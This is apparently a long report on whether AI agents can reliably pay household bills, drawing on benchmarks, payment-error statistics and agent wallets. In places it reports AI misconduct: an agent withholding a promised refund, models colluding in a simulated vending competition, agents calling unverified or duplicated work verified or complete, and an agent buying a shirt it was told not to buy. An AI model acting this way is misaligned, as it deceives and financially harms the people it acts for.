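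Submitting the transfer is different because it must happen only once. The copies have to vote on the instruction first, and then a single program can send it.

Judging whether a bill is genuine is much less like the puzzle. A forged invoice may contain a legible account number that belongs to a thief, and every copy of the model will read it correctly. Li and Hai's results suggest that copies of one model would usually reach the same verdict on such an invoice. They also show that the best voting rule becomes stricter as wrong approvals become more costly. Paying a thief is usually worse than paying a supplier a day late, so it makes sense to require a unanimous vote for approval. Any disputed bill would then go to the owner, but a forged one would get there only if at least one copy objected.

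If voting made copying perfect but the agent still misjudged one bill in 1,000, a consumer with ten bills a month could expect 1.2 wrong payments in a decade. The chance of having none would be 30%.

More votes would not lower that figure if all the copies lacked the same fact. Suppose the owner has already paid the water bill in cash. The bank account has no record of the payment, so every copy that checks the account will conclude the bill is still due. One check of the water company's record would settle the question.

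## Work that carries mistakes forward: simulated shops, bookkeeping and failed recoveries

An agent that starts each bill afresh still needs a record of whom it pays, which account numbers to use and which bills it has already paid. A mistake in that record lasts until someone corrects it. Benchmarks that reset the database before every attempt can't measure this. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of research on long tasks, distinguishes task length from long-term memory. A task is long if it takes many steps, and a system has long-term memory if information from one session is still available in a later one. An agent that pays bills for a decade does very short tasks but relies on memory that lasts for years.

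### One wrong account number

Suppose an agent pays a household's 20 suppliers every month, making 2,400 payments in ten years, and miscopies an account number once in 1,000 times. If it copies the number from the invoice every time, the household can expect 2.4 wrong payments, scattered over the decade, and has about a 91% chance of at least one.

If the agent instead copies each number once and stores it, it has only 20 chances to get one wrong, and 98% of households never have a wrong number. But a household with one wrong number sends 120 payments to the wrong account if nobody notices, which adds up to $48,000 at $400 a bill. The average over all households is still 2.4 wrong payments. If the owner notices after the second wrong payment, the average falls to 0.04.

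Storing account numbers helps a lot when someone finds the errors quickly. An electricity company will send a reminder when its money doesn't arrive, but nobody sends one for a monthly transfer to the owner's own savings account, so an error there could last for years. A correct number can also become wrong when a supplier changes banks.

### Simulated and real shops

Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, created Vending-Bench in 2025 to see how long a model can keep a simple business going. The agent runs a simulated vending machine, where an order it forgets today leaves shelves empty next week. Wang and colleagues note that every model in the original test had runs that went off course. Models misread delivery schedules, forgot orders or got stuck in loops. These breakdowns did not coincide with the model's context (the text it can take in at once) filling up, so a larger context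 would probably not have prevented them.

Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes the current version, which lasts a simulated year. The agent orders stock, sets prices, pays daily fees and haggles with suppliers, some of whom try to cheat it. The score is the average final balance over five runs. In early 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 finished with $8,017, Google's Gemini 3 with $5,478 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 with $3,591, according to TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business*. Andon Labs calculated that a good strategy would earn about $63,000, roughly eight times Claude's score.

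The newest result, from August 2026, comes from a competitive version of the simulation. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 ran a machine against GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 and had the highest average balance, $11,182. This figure isn't directly comparable with the earlier ones because competitors take customers from one another.

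A simulated shop's final balance is a poor measure of payment errors, because it also depends on pricing and bargaining, which a household's agent hardly needs. Five runs are also too few to rule out frequent bankruptcy, since an agent that goes bankrupt in 45% of its runs still has a 5% chance of surviving all five.

In the simulation, Claude Opus 4.6 promised a refund to a customer who had bought an expired Snickers bar, then decided not to pay it because "every dollar matters". The household equivalent would be an agent telling a payee to expect a bill payment and then deciding not to make it.

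Anthropic and Andon Labs have also let models run real shops. IntuitionLabs' *Andon Labs' Project Vend* (2026) describes two phases of this experiment. In the first, the agent could research suppliers, answer customers and manage stock, but it made no profit because its mistakes and overgenerous discounts compounded. The business did better in the second phase, with a newer model, new instructions, and more tools and roles. These all changed at once, so it's impossible to tell how much the newer model contributed.

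In another trial, one agent ran a kiosk in a newspaper's offices and a second supervised it as chief executive. They started with $1,000 and ruined the business by buying a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, according to Futurism. The supervising agent evidently did not stop these purchases.

Such trials involve little real money. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) lists seven machines, more than 500 users and total sales of just over $14,000, about what the average American consumer pays out in two months.

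### Closing the books every month

Bookkeeping resembles paying bills more than running a shop does, because most entries have a right answer. It also carries mistakes forward, since January's closing balance is February's opening balance. If an agent enters an $80 bill twice in January and makes no other mistake all year, its December balance is still wrong by $80.

In 2025, the AI research company Penrose tested AI models' bookkeeping with AccountingBench. Models closed the books of a real software company month by month for a year, and Penrose compared the results with those of certified accountants. After the first month, the strongest models' balances were typically within 1% of the accountants', but they matched less closely as the year went on, according to Public Accountant's *The experiment that suggests AI accountants won't replace you (yet)*.

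Newer models would probably do better, but the newer accounting tests, from DualEntry, which sells accounting software, don't measure how mistakes carry forward. Their tasks are separate, so a mistake in one cannot affect the next. In April 2026, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 92% on classifying transactions and writing journal entries but only 50% on month-end closing, according to DualEntry's *Claude Opus 4.7 Dethrones GPT-5.4 on Accounting AI Benchmark* (2026). In a later round, the best model still got about one task in six wrong, according to DualEntry's *Elon Musk's Grok Beat ChatGPT & Claude at Accounting* (2026).

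The tasks in Mercor's *Introducing new APEX-Accounting benchmark, built with Ramp* are more realistic. More than 40 accounting professionals wrote them, and each takes place in a fictional company with its own accounts and history. But each task is set at a single month-end, so mistakes don't carry forward in this test either. Mercor found that a model may spot a discrepancy early and then omit it from the final entry or contradict it. Faulty reasoning was the main cause of 79% of failures for Anthropic's Fable 5 and 75% for GPT-5.6 Sol, so better search tools would not fix most of these failures.

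### How often agents repair their mistakes

Agents often fail to act on evidence of a mistake. Wang and colleagues collected 95 failed runs by teams of agents, mostly answering research questions, and had a language model trace each failure to its origin. The mistake typically occurred about a fifth of the way through the run. In 68 runs (72%), evidence contradicting the mistake appeared before the run failed, but in 60 of those (88%) no agent acted on it. In 19 runs, an agent acknowledged the evidence and continued anyway. One checking agent noted that some distances were "simulated" but still reported the results as verified.

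Agents responded to a problem in 34 runs, usually by retrying or making a new plan. None of these responses fully removed the faulty state, and only four removed part of it. Typically, the new plan changed the next action but kept the false information behind the old one. Similarly, a payment agent that has stored the wrong account number for the electricity company might receive a reminder, treat the payment as missing, and send the money to the same account again.

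These results don't give a repair rate, because the researchers studied only failed runs and traced each failure to a mistake that had survived to the end. Suppose agents make a serious mistake in 200 of 1,000 runs and repair it in 150. Someone who examines only the 50 runs that fail will find no successful repairs, although the true repair rate is 75%. Even the failed runs studied contained some repairs. In 11 of them, human reviewers had blamed an earlier mistake, but in most cases the agents had repaired it before a different mistake caused the failure.

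The 72% figure is more informative, since a run can fail without containing any evidence of its mistake. It suggests that a separate check could catch many failures. The researchers judged that an independent reader of the unused evidence would have caught 74% of them, though they did not rerun any agents to test this. Restoring the agent to an earlier saved state would have been enough in only 35 runs. In 56 others, the fault lay in the plan, the instructions or the stopping rule, which the restored agent would have followed again. In 92 of the 95 runs, no action affected an outside system, so the study provides little evidence about mistakes that have already moved money.

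*ReflectPO* (Li and Cai, 2026) measured a real repair rate because it included successful runs, but it used a small model, Qwen3-8B. A stronger model checked every step Qwen3-8B took on two sets of tool-use tasks. About 19.5% of the steps were faulty, and Qwen3-8B later repaired 18.7% of those.

| Tasks | Faulty steps | Faulty steps later repaired | Runs with mistakes in which the model repaired them all |
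|---|---|---|---|
| BFCL-v3 | 16.3% | 19.2% | 18.0% |
| τ²-bench | 28.7% | 17.5% | 3.4% |
| Both | 19.5% | 18.7% | 14.2% |

The model repaired nearly the same share of faulty steps on both sets. But it made more mistakes on τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench, and therefore rarely repaired all of them. A leading model makes fewer mistakes and probably repairs a larger share, so 19% is likely too low for a current payment agent.

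*The Long-Horizon Task Mirage* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) examined more than 3,100 runs by versions of GPT-5 and Claude. As tasks got longer, planning mistakes and forgotten instructions came to dominate the failures. For example, an agent might forget that its owner is disputing a bill and pay it.

### What repair is worth over ten years

The three-state model by Wang and colleagues can also describe a household's payment records from month to month. The records are correct, faulty but repairable, or failed, meaning that the household has permanently lost money. Each month, correct records become faulty with probability q. Faulty records are repaired with probability r, fail with probability b, or stay faulty for another month.

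A fault therefore ends in permanent loss with probability b/(r + b). Let T be the average number of months until a permanent loss when the records start out correct, and U the average when they start out faulty. A fault takes 1/q months to appear on average, so T = 1/q + U. From the faulty state, one month passes and the records then become correct, stay faulty or fail, so U = 1 + rT + (1 − r − b)U. Solving the two equations gives

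T = (q + r + b) / (qb)

The table shows the chance of getting through 120 months without a permanent loss if b is 10%. All the rates are illustrative.

| Chance of a new fault each month (q) | No repair | 30% chance of repair each month | 80% chance of repair each month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 11% | 57% | 77% |
| 1% | 33% | 75% | 88% |
| 0.2% | 80% | 94% | 97% |

With a 2% monthly fault rate and no repair, 11% of households avoid a permanent loss. An 80% monthly chance of repair raises this to 77%, nearly as much as cutting the fault rate tenfold would. Meeting a strict standard by repair alone is still difficult. An agent with a 0.1% error rate would need to correct 99.1% of its errors, which would require r to be about 110 times b.

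Repair also can't help when the first mistake is irreversible. At a 2% monthly fault rate, if one fault in ten causes an immediate permanent loss, no amount of repair can raise the ten-year figure above 79%. *Always-On Agents* (2026) points out that an agent often can't undo a payment because it doesn't control the account that received the money. Banks can reverse some payments. Of the 435 works in that survey, only 27 offer any way to roll back an agent's actions.

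### When a recovery does harm

A repair attempt can cause a new error. In *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong*, Trofimov and Novikov (2026) studied agents that write programs to operate simulated everyday apps. Sometimes a program crashed halfway, for example after adding a product to a shopping cart but before ordering it. In 24.6% of confirmed cases (95% interval 16% to 34%), the agent's attempt to carry on did harm that remained at the end of the run.

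Two-thirds of these harmful attempts repeated an action the agent had already taken. In the others, the agent deleted data or made a new mistake, such as ordering the wrong product. If less certain cases are included, 51 attempts did harm, and the agents repaired the harm in only two. These cases are better evidence about repair than the 95 failed runs, because the researchers selected them for a program crash, whether or not the run later succeeded. But most of the models were old, and only nine of the 200 sampled cases came from models released in 2026.

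For payments, the most obvious danger is paying twice. Banks and payment companies usually guard against this with a reference number, which engineers call an idempotency key. If the same number arrives twice, the bank treats the second request as a repeat and doesn't pay again. An agent can get past this check without meaning to:

1. The agent asks the bank to send $84 to the electricity company and attaches a reference number that it has just made up.
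2. The bank sends the money, but the connection drops before the confirmation arrives.
3. The agent crashes, and its software restarts it from a copy saved before the payment.
4. The restarted agent has no memory of paying. It writes the request again, with a new reference number.
5. The bank finds no match for the new number and sends another $84.

An ordinary program would have sent exactly the same request again, but a language model writes a new one, and rounding differences in the chips can change its wording even with deliberate randomness switched off. In *ACRFence*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) restarted an agent ten times after a simulated bank transfer, and it paid twice every time. It never paid twice in ten runs without a restart. The experiment shows that restarts can cause double payments, but it doesn't measure how often agents restart at the wrong moment. The researchers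 also found reports of related problems in 12 widely used agent frameworks, none of which guarantees that an action happens exactly once.

### Why checking first is not always enough

An agent that still remembers the first attempt can check whether the payment went through before trying again. Current models are good at this. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live* (Li, 2026) tested nine recent models on simulated services, including billing and email. When a confirmation was lost, the six leading models repeated the action in 0.5% of cases.

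The same models carried out the action twice in 56% of cases when the first request was delayed rather than lost. The agent looked for the action, found nothing and sent a second request, and then both went through. Li proves that checking alone can't prevent this unless the delay has a known limit. Until the delayed request arrives, the agent sees exactly what it would see if the request had been lost, so an agent that eventually resends a lost request will also resend a delayed one if the delay is long enough.

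Waiting helps if delays are short. When requests took 90 seconds, waiting two minutes before checking led to exactly one action in 99% of cases. When delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, waiting an hour did so in only 84%.

Reference numbers worked better. Few of Li's simulated services accepted them at first, so he repeated the test with four of the models and made every service accept reference numbers.

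| What went wrong | Duplicates when few services accepted reference numbers | Duplicates when all did | Duplicates when all did and software attached the numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| The confirmation was lost | 9% | 4% | 0% |
| The request was delayed | 61% | 9% | 7% |
| The network delivered the request twice | 74% | 7% | 0% |

None of the 432 retries of delayed requests that kept the original number produced a duplicate, but both retries in which the agent made up a new number did. Weaker or forgetful agents may change the number far more often. Trofimov and Novikov cite an experiment in which agents did so in 29 of 66 recoveries. It is safer for ordinary software to assign the number and store it outside the agent, where a restart can't change it.

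A fixed reference number can prevent duplicate payments only if the bank checks it. In *UndoBench*, Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026) deliberately dropped confirmations after an action had gone through. Two small models following a simple retry rule duplicated the action in 53% of trials, with rates of 60% for subscription renewals and 35% for wire transfers. Fixed reference numbers reduced duplicates of both kinds of payment to zero. But five other services in the test ignored the numbers, and every trial on those services still ended in a duplicate.

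Suppose one payment confirmation in 1,000 goes missing. The average consumer's agent would then face 5.6 missing confirmations in a decade. If it restarted and made up a new reference number each time, it would pay twice in every case. At the 53% rate, it would make about three duplicate payments. In Li's tests, leading models duplicated 1.5% of faulty requests to services that accept reference numbers. At that rate, the expected number of duplicates over the decade is 0.08, and 92% of consumers would have none. Duplicates alone would still affect 0.0015% of payments, more than the 0.0009% limit for all errors.

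*The Defect Is in the Arithmetic Between the Files* (2026) explains that a server also keeps each reference number for only a limited time, after which it treats a retry as a new payment. If a bank kept numbers for one day and the agent's software was down for a weekend, a retry on Monday could pay Friday's bill again. To avoid this, the software should record each payment before sending it and, after any failure, ask the bank what happened. *Idempotency Is Not Recovery* (2026) found that without this check, some outcomes stayed unknown even when duplicate protection worked.

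A bank could instead block payments that repeat an earlier payee and amount, but this would also block legitimate ones. Two $20 transfers to a friend on the same evening may be a mistake, or they may be for dinner and a taxi. Trofimov and Novikov checked a similar rule against their data. It would have caught every harmful action in 14 to 18 of the 30 confirmed harmful recoveries, but in 30 cases it would also have matched actions that the task required.

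When Li's agents had duplicated an action, they reported the task as completed in 90% of cases, so the owner may have to find the duplicate on a bank statement.

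## How often existing payment systems go wrong

People, companies and banks already send many wrong payments and correct most of them. Their error rates are a useful standard for judging an agent. The best records come from the Automated Clearing House (ACH), the US network for moving money between bank accounts, because a bank that returns a payment must attach a code for the reason. *2025 ACH Network Volume and Value* (2026), published by Nacha, which writes the network's rules, counts 35.2 billion payments in 2025. Of these, 19.6 billion were debits, in which the payee collects money from the payer's account, and 15.6 billion were credits, in which the payer sends the money.

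### How a debit comes back

Suppose an electricity company collects $84 from a customer by ACH debit. The company's bank sends the request to the customer's bank, which takes the money from the account. If the customer's bank can't do this, for example because the account has closed, it returns the debit. Nacha's *Request for Comment/Request for Information* (2026) gives the usual deadline as the opening of business on the second banking day after settlement. If the debit goes through and the customer then denies authorising it, the bank has longer to return it but needs a written statement from the customer.

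Nacha monitors three return rates. For each, its *ACH Network Risk and Enforcement Topics* gives the level at which Nacha starts looking into a company and the 2013 average for the whole network.

| Return rate | Debits it covers | Nacha's level | Network average, 2013 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised | The customer denies authorising the debit, or disputes its amount or date | 0.5% | 0.03% |
| Administrative | The account has closed, doesn't exist or has an invalid number | 3% | 0.33% |
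| Overall | All returns, including those for insufficient funds and stopped payments | 15% | 1.42% |

A company calculates its rate by dividing the debits returned in the past two months by the debits it sent in that time. Nacha's *How to Calculate Unauthorized Return Rate Threshold* gives the example of 500 returns from 100,000 debits, which is exactly the 0.5% limit. If a company goes above this limit, its bank may have to report it to Nacha and could face a fine. Going above 3% or 15% only allows Nacha to open an inquiry. Marsh (2015) explains in *ACH, Return Rates, and the Case for Transparency* that a company can keep unauthorised returns low by getting proper permission for every debit, but the other returns have many causes.

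Nacha set these levels to identify unusually bad senders, so typical rates are much lower. In 2013, the average unauthorised return rate was about a sixteenth of the limit, and the average administrative return rate was a ninth of its level.

The share of ACH debits returned as unauthorised fell from 0.06% in 2005 to 0.03% in 2012, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta. It has since risen. *Should RDFIs Have a Role in Identifying First-Party Fraud?* (Bennett, 2026) puts the current average at 0.05%, or nearly ten million returns a year at 2025 volumes. If all 5,640 payments the average consumer makes in a decade were ACH debits, about 1.7 would be returned as unauthorised at a rate of 0.03%, and about 2.8 at 0.05%.

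### What the unauthorised rate misses

Customers can dispute debits that were correct. *Rising to the Challenge of First-party Fraud* (Bennett, 2026) points out that people often report a debit as unauthorised when they don't recognise it on their statement or can't easily cancel the arrangement behind it. Others lie to get their money back. In a survey of 11 banks described in *First-Party Fraud and the Role of the RDFI* (Bennett, 2025), every bank rated the seriousness of fraud by account holders at least 3 out of 5. According to Compliance Alliance, some banks return a debit with little or no review of the customer's claim. False claims may therefore explain part of the rise from 0.03% to 0.05%.

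Since 2020, banks have used a separate return code for authorised debits with a mistake in them, such as a wrong date or amount. Before that, Nacha had them use the same code for these as for debits the customer never authorised. Both codes count towards the unauthorised rate, so the change only moved returns from one code to the other and does not explain the rise.

The rate also misses every wrong debit that nobody disputes. If an electricity company overcharges a customer by $3 and the customer doesn't notice, the network records a successful payment. Let r be the return rate, f the share of returns that involve no real error, and v the share of real errors that customers dispute. The true error rate is

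r × (1 − f) / v

With the published rate r at 0.05%, the true error rate is 0.08% if a fifth of returns involve no error and customers dispute half of all errors. It is about 0.03% if half of returns involve no error and customers dispute 90% of errors. These shares are guesses, but they show that the published rate could be too high or too low.

### Mistyped numbers and double payments

Payment networks count returned payments, not typing mistakes, so anyone estimating how often people enter the wrong details has to work from the returns. The administrative rate of 0.33% is a rough starting point. At that rate, 5,640 debits would produce about 19 returns. The rate overstates typing mistakes by including closed accounts, but it also misses some, because a mistyped number that belongs to a stranger's account may cause no return and a mistyped amount doesn't count as an administrative problem.

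Companies also reuse stored account numbers, so the error rate per payment is much lower than the error rate per number. Suppose a company debits each account monthly for two years, and every bad number causes one return before the company fixes it. A return rate of 0.33% per payment then means that about 8% of the stored numbers were wrong from the start or stopped working within the two years.

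Faster Payments is the UK's main system for transfers between bank accounts. *Payment Statistics November 2025* (2025) records about 478,000 return payments that month out of 446 million payments in total, or 0.11%. At that rate, about six in 5,640 payments would be returns. A receiving bank typically sends money back because it can't credit the account, and the payer can then try again.

If a payer enters an account number that belongs to the wrong person, the transfer succeeds, and the payer's bank has to ask the other bank to recover the money. Pay.UK, which runs Faster Payments, tracks these recovery claims as a share of transfers but publishes only how that share has changed over time. A survey by Moneyhub, a company that sells an alternative to typing in account numbers, found that one person in ten had accidentally paid the wrong person, according to FF News. Converting this to an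 error rate per transfer requires a guess at how many transfers each person had made. If each had made 1,000, the rate was about 0.01%.

Duplicate payments are just as hard to count. ACH has a return code for them, but Nacha reports it together with seven other routine codes, including those for closed accounts and stopped payments. The eight codes make up about 35% of returns. Even a separate figure would leave out most of the invoices that businesses pay twice. If a company pays a $5,000 invoice on Monday and again the following week, the network processes both as valid payments, and the supplier may deduct the extra $5,000 from the next bill.

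Software can also make many wrong payments at once. On 23 April 2021, the payment processor ACI sent more than 1.4 million erroneous ACH debits for mortgage payments, according to the CFPB's *Consent Order* (2023), an agreement with the US consumer finance regulator. The debits totaled more than $2.3 billion and affected 478,568 bank accounts. At 2025 volumes, the incident would add only 0.007 percentage points to a year's error rate for debits, even though the affected accounts averaged about three wrong debits, totaling about $4,800, in one day.

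### Checking the payee's name

Since 2020, British banks have been adding Confirmation of Payee, a service that compares the payee's name with the name on the account before money moves. By the end of 2025, more than 330 organisations used it and ran over 2.7 million checks a day, according to *Pay.UK publishes 2025 annual report*.

The check seems to have prevented many misdirected payments. *Confirmation of Payee the journey so far* reports a 53% fall in recovery claims as a share of payments. Finextra's later *Confirmation of Payee five years on* reports a 59% fall in claims for payments to an incorrect account. Its author helped to build the service, and a comparison over time can't separate the effect of the check from other changes in banking. Even if the check caused the whole 59% fall, it cut the error rate by a factor of 2.4, while a 99.9% agent's error rate would have to fall by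 a factor of about 110 to meet the strictest household limit.

Banks in the euro area have had to offer a similar check since 9 October 2025. According to Banco de España's *New Verification of Payee service launches for free on 9 October 2025* (2025), the payer's bank sends the name and account number to the payee's bank, which answers that they match, nearly match or don't match, or that it can't check. After a near match, the payer sees the name registered for the account.

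Early Verification of Payee checks produced many warnings. In Luxembourg, 60% of checks gave a match, 19% a near match and 14% no match, while 7% could not be carried out, according to ABBL's *Verification of Payee consolidation in Europe and strong adoption in Luxembourg*. In France, about 80% of 180 million checks gave a full or partial match in the first month, according to Natixis CIB's *Verification of Payee*.

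Most of these warnings must be false alarms. Suppose ten of every 10,000 transfers have the wrong account number and the check catches all ten. At Luxembourg's rate, 1,400 of the 10,000 would get a "no match", so only one warning in 140 would point to a real mistake. The usual cause of a false alarm is probably a business whose invoices carry a different name from its bank account. Payers seem to know that most warnings are false, because Natixis CIB found that the checks had little effect on the number of transfers. But people who get used to dismissing false alarms may also dismiss a warning about a real mistake.

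An agent could handle this better, because it needs to confirm each payee's name only once. At Luxembourg's rate, an agent that sets up 20 suppliers for a household can expect about three "no match" results. The owner could confirm those three with the suppliers, and the agent would treat any later change of name or number as suspicious. This protects the household only if the bank runs the check. Bank of Ireland's UK arm missed its deadline for introducing Confirmation of Payee, and its customers paid about £6.9 billion to more than 1.14 million new payees without the check, according to FF News.

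### Fraud on cards and transfers

A name check can't help when the payer has the right account but the payee is dishonest. *Annual Fraud Report 2026*, from the British banks' trade body UK Finance, separates these scams from those in which a criminal diverts money meant for someone else. Diverted payments fell from over half of scam losses in 2020 to just under a quarter in 2025. Losses to dishonest payees, such as sellers of goods that don't exist, rose by 35% in a single year, and an agent that shops online would face this kind of scam.

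UK Finance counted 519,433 scam payments in 2025, meaning transfers that customers made themselves after a criminal tricked them. That is equal to 0.009% of the 5.5 billion Faster Payments that year, or about one in 10,600. The true share is slightly different because some scam payments went through other systems. Discovering a scam also takes time, sometimes years, so the 2025 total includes older payments and leaves out many that victims haven't yet recognised.

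Card frauds are more frequent but smaller. UK Finance recorded 3.78 million cases in 2025, with losses equal to 0.057% of spending. It counts each defrauded card as one case, however many payments the criminal made with it, so the number of cases doesn't give an error rate per payment.

EBA and ECB's *2025 Report on Payment Fraud* (2025), from the EU's banking regulator and central bank, counts individual payments. In 2024, about 17 million of 111 billion payments with EU and EEA cards were fraudulent, or 0.015%. The rate was 0.068% for remote card payments and 0.003% for those made in person. The remote rate is the relevant one for agents, since nearly all their card payments would be remote. Credit transfers had a fraud rate of only 0.002%. Some banks submitted incomplete reports or misclassified payments, and none of these figures includes honest mistakes.

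Fraud rates also depend on how fast transfers are. Between 2022 and 2024, the number of instant euro transfers in the countries with full data grew by 98%, while the number of fraudulent ones grew by 175%. The fraudulent share of transfers therefore rose by about 39%, although the fraudulent share of their value fell. Instant transfers reached nearly 31% of all euro transfers by October 2025, according to the European Payments Council's *Status update on SCT Inst scheme QR code standardisation and VoP scheme*. Instant transfers give a bank or an agent's owner very little time to stop a mistake.

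### Existing rates and the error-free decade

The strictest household limit is an error rate of 0.0009% per payment, which gives a 95% chance of no errors in 5,640 payments. The table compares this limit with the error rates of existing payment systems.

| What the rate counts | Rate | Expected number in 5,640 payments | Multiple of the 0.0009% limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| US debits with administrative returns, 2013 | 0.33% | 19 | 360 |
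| UK Faster Payments sent back, November 2025 | 0.11% | 6.0 | 120 |
| EU remote card payments, fraud, 2024 | 0.068% | 3.8 | 75 |
| US debits returned as unauthorised, 2026 | 0.05% | 2.8 | 55 |
| All EU card payments, fraud, 2024 | 0.015% | 0.9 | 17 |
| UK transfers, scams, 2025 | 0.009% | 0.5 | 10 |
| EU credit transfers, fraud, 2024 | 0.002% | 0.1 | 2 |
| EU direct debits, fraud, 2024 | 0.0004% | 0.02 | 0.4 |

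Only the fraud rate for EU direct debits is below the limit, and that figure includes refunds only when the bank knew fraud was involved. Each rate covers one kind of failure, but a household is exposed to several at once. Almost nobody who pays by card and bank transfer today has a 95% chance of going ten years without an error.

Over 5,640 payments, an agent with 99.99% accuracy would make an expected 0.56 errors, fewer than the 0.9 frauds expected in the same number of card payments. At 99.9%, it would make 5.6, close to the number of Faster Payments that bounce. The agent's errors would add to the existing ones, because it sends payments through the same networks and criminals can steal its card details too.

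The comparison also counts a bounced transfer and a stolen house deposit as one error each. In the EU in 2024, the average fraudulent card payment was worth €76 and the average fraudulent credit transfer €2,155. Multiplying these amounts by the fraud rates gives expected fraud of about €66 over 5,640 card payments and about €240 over 5,640 transfers. The expected amount is more than three times as high for transfers, even though their fraud rate is roughly a seventh of the rate for card payments.

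### Why people trust systems with these error rates

Most errors in existing systems are small. The average loss per case of UK card fraud fell from £410 in 2015 to £158 in 2025, as criminals switched to making more but smaller purchases. But some scams cause very large losses. Fake investments made up 6% of UK scam cases in 2025 but 38% of the money lost, an average of nearly £15,000 per case.

Banks can also reverse many errors. British banks refund almost all card fraud, and victims of scams got back 61% of the money they lost in 2025. In the ACI incident, the company offset the wrong debits before money left most of the accounts, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB settles action against processor of mortgage payments* (2023). Transfers are harder to reverse than card payments or debits. In the EU, customers bore about 85% of the losses from fraudulent credit transfers in 2024,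 compared with 38% for cards. An agent that logs in to a bank account and sends transfers is therefore using one of the payment methods that are hardest to reverse.

Banks also make mistakes when they return payments. A company's bank can reject a return that arrives late, goes to the wrong place or contains wrong data. Nacha counts more than 337,000 such rejections in 2025, and in about 89,000 cases the customer's bank replied that the return had been correct. If banks still returned debits at the 2013 rate of 1.42%, they made about 280 million returns in 2025 and rejected roughly one in 800. Even a long-established system for correcting payments therefore has an error rate of around 0.1%, although many of these disputes end with a corrected return.

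Most importantly, someone usually notices when a payment goes wrong. If an account is closed, the bank returns the payment within two banking days, and a cardholder who sees a purchase from a city they have never visited calls the bank. Nacha has proposed making the deadline for the eight routine return codes nine and a half hours earlier, starting in September 2028, partly so that companies stop sending more debits to accounts that can't accept them. When the payer sees nothing wrong, payments can continue. Romance scam victims made an average of 9.7 payments per case in 2025, compared with about 1.5 for scams involving goods that never arrived.

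Errors are harder to notice when an agent makes the payments. People recognise a wrong payment partly by remembering what they bought and whom they meant to pay, and an owner who has handed over the bills doesn't have those memories. A duplicate $84 payment to the electricity company looks like any other bill on the statement. The owner might also dispute correct payments because the payee's name is unfamiliar, as people already do with debits they don't recognise. A list of the agent's payments, with the invoice behind each one, would let the owner check for duplicates and identify unfamiliar payees.

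## Who pays when an agent gets it wrong: wallets, limits and refunds

An owner's chance of getting the money back after a wrong payment depends partly on how the agent paid. If the agent paid by card through one of the new agent wallets, the card's usual protections apply. If it logged in to the owner's bank account and sent a transfer, the owner may bear the whole loss. Several large American banks rewrote their terms in late 2026 to make customers responsible for what outside agents do.

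### Buying through ChatGPT Wallet

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Wallet with American Express, Mastercard and Visa on 13 November 2026. *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (OpenAI, 2026) describes it as the first wallet that hides card details from the agent and requires a security check for every purchase. The wallet works through OpenAI's "dots" agents and is so far open only to adult ChatGPT Pro subscribers in the US.

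Suppose a user asks the agent for running shoes in size 9 for under $100. Going by the account in Constantin's *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be ‘safe and easy to use’* (2026), the purchase would run as follows:

1. The user adds a card to the wallet, which is necessary only once.
2. The agent finds a pair for $90 and shows the user the item, the total and the card.
3. The user approves with a face or fingerprint scan, which creates a record of what the user allowed.
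4. The card network issues a payment token, a stand-in card number with its own security code and expiry date.
5. The agent pays with the token, and the charge goes to the real card. Neither the agent nor the shop sees the real number.

Tokens limit what a thief can do. In OpenAI's *Delegated Payment Spec*, an earlier design for purchases inside ChatGPT, each token works once, up to a maximum amount and until a set date. Someone who stole a token capped at $90 couldn't spend $9,000 with it. But a token can't stop an agent from buying the wrong item at the right price, such as the same shoes in the wrong size.

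The wallet can't yet run a household's payments unattended because the user approves every purchase. Constantin reports that OpenAI expects users to eventually hand purchases over to the agent entirely, with limits on spending, categories or time periods. Shlomit Wagman, a fellow at Harvard Kennedy School, thinks this change is inevitable and desirable. She describes an agent that needs approval each time as "a faster checkout button" in *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?* (Wagman, 2026).

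Some purchases will fail because the shop blocks the agent. Amazon doesn't let outside agents buy on its site, and United Airlines has said it will stop them booking tickets. Other shops may block agents by accident, since many have tuned their fraud filters to stop automated checkouts, as Pogorelec points out in *ChatGPT Wallet lets agents pay without seeing your card number* (2026). A declined payment matters more for an insurance premium than for a pair of shoes, because the premium goes unpaid if nobody notices.

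### What the records can prove

In 2025, Mastercard launched Agent Pay and Visa launched Intelligent Commerce. Both give an agent a token in place of the card number and let the cardholder restrict the agent's spending. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), also from 2025, focuses on evidence, using digitally signed records called mandates to show what the user allowed. In the launch version, the user signs the exact basket and price if present for the purchase, or, if they will be absent, a description of what the agent may buy, including limits such as a maximum price.

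Mandates are meant for disputes like one in Luitel's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026). A user tells an agent to find a shirt for less than $30 but not to buy it, and the agent buys it anyway. The shop accepts the order because the user gave the agent general access to the account weeks earlier. The shop has a record of the order from the user's account, the AI company has a record of the instruction, and the payment company has a record of the charge. All three records may be accurate, but nothing in them connects the charge to the instruction.

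Luitel proposes giving each task a reference number that would be attached to every request and appear in all three companies' records. The AI company would sign a statement of the task's limits, and the shop would check it before taking payment. In the shirt example, the shop would see that the task did not include buying and would refuse the order. AP2 provides some of this evidence, but it does not settle who bears the loss.

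The AI AGENT Act (S. 5051), which Senator Mark Warner introduced in the US Senate on 21 July 2026, addresses part of the same problem. It defines a "custodial user agent" as one that acts for a user in a transparent, documented, limited and revocable way, and it generally requires such agents to keep real-time records of what they do. It also directs the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to find or develop standards for verifying that a user delegated authority to an agent. Luitel criticises the bill for not expressly requiring records that link the AI company, the shop and the payment company. NIST's early work leaves out most consumer agents because it starts with agents that operate inside a single organisation.

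Even perfect records can't show that an agent understood its owner. In Wagman's example, an agent with a $5,000 budget for a family holiday books nonrefundable flights for the wrong weekend and a hotel 40 minutes from the beach. The family authorised the spending and every company delivered what the agent ordered, so nobody in the chain has obviously done anything wrong.

### Disputing a purchase

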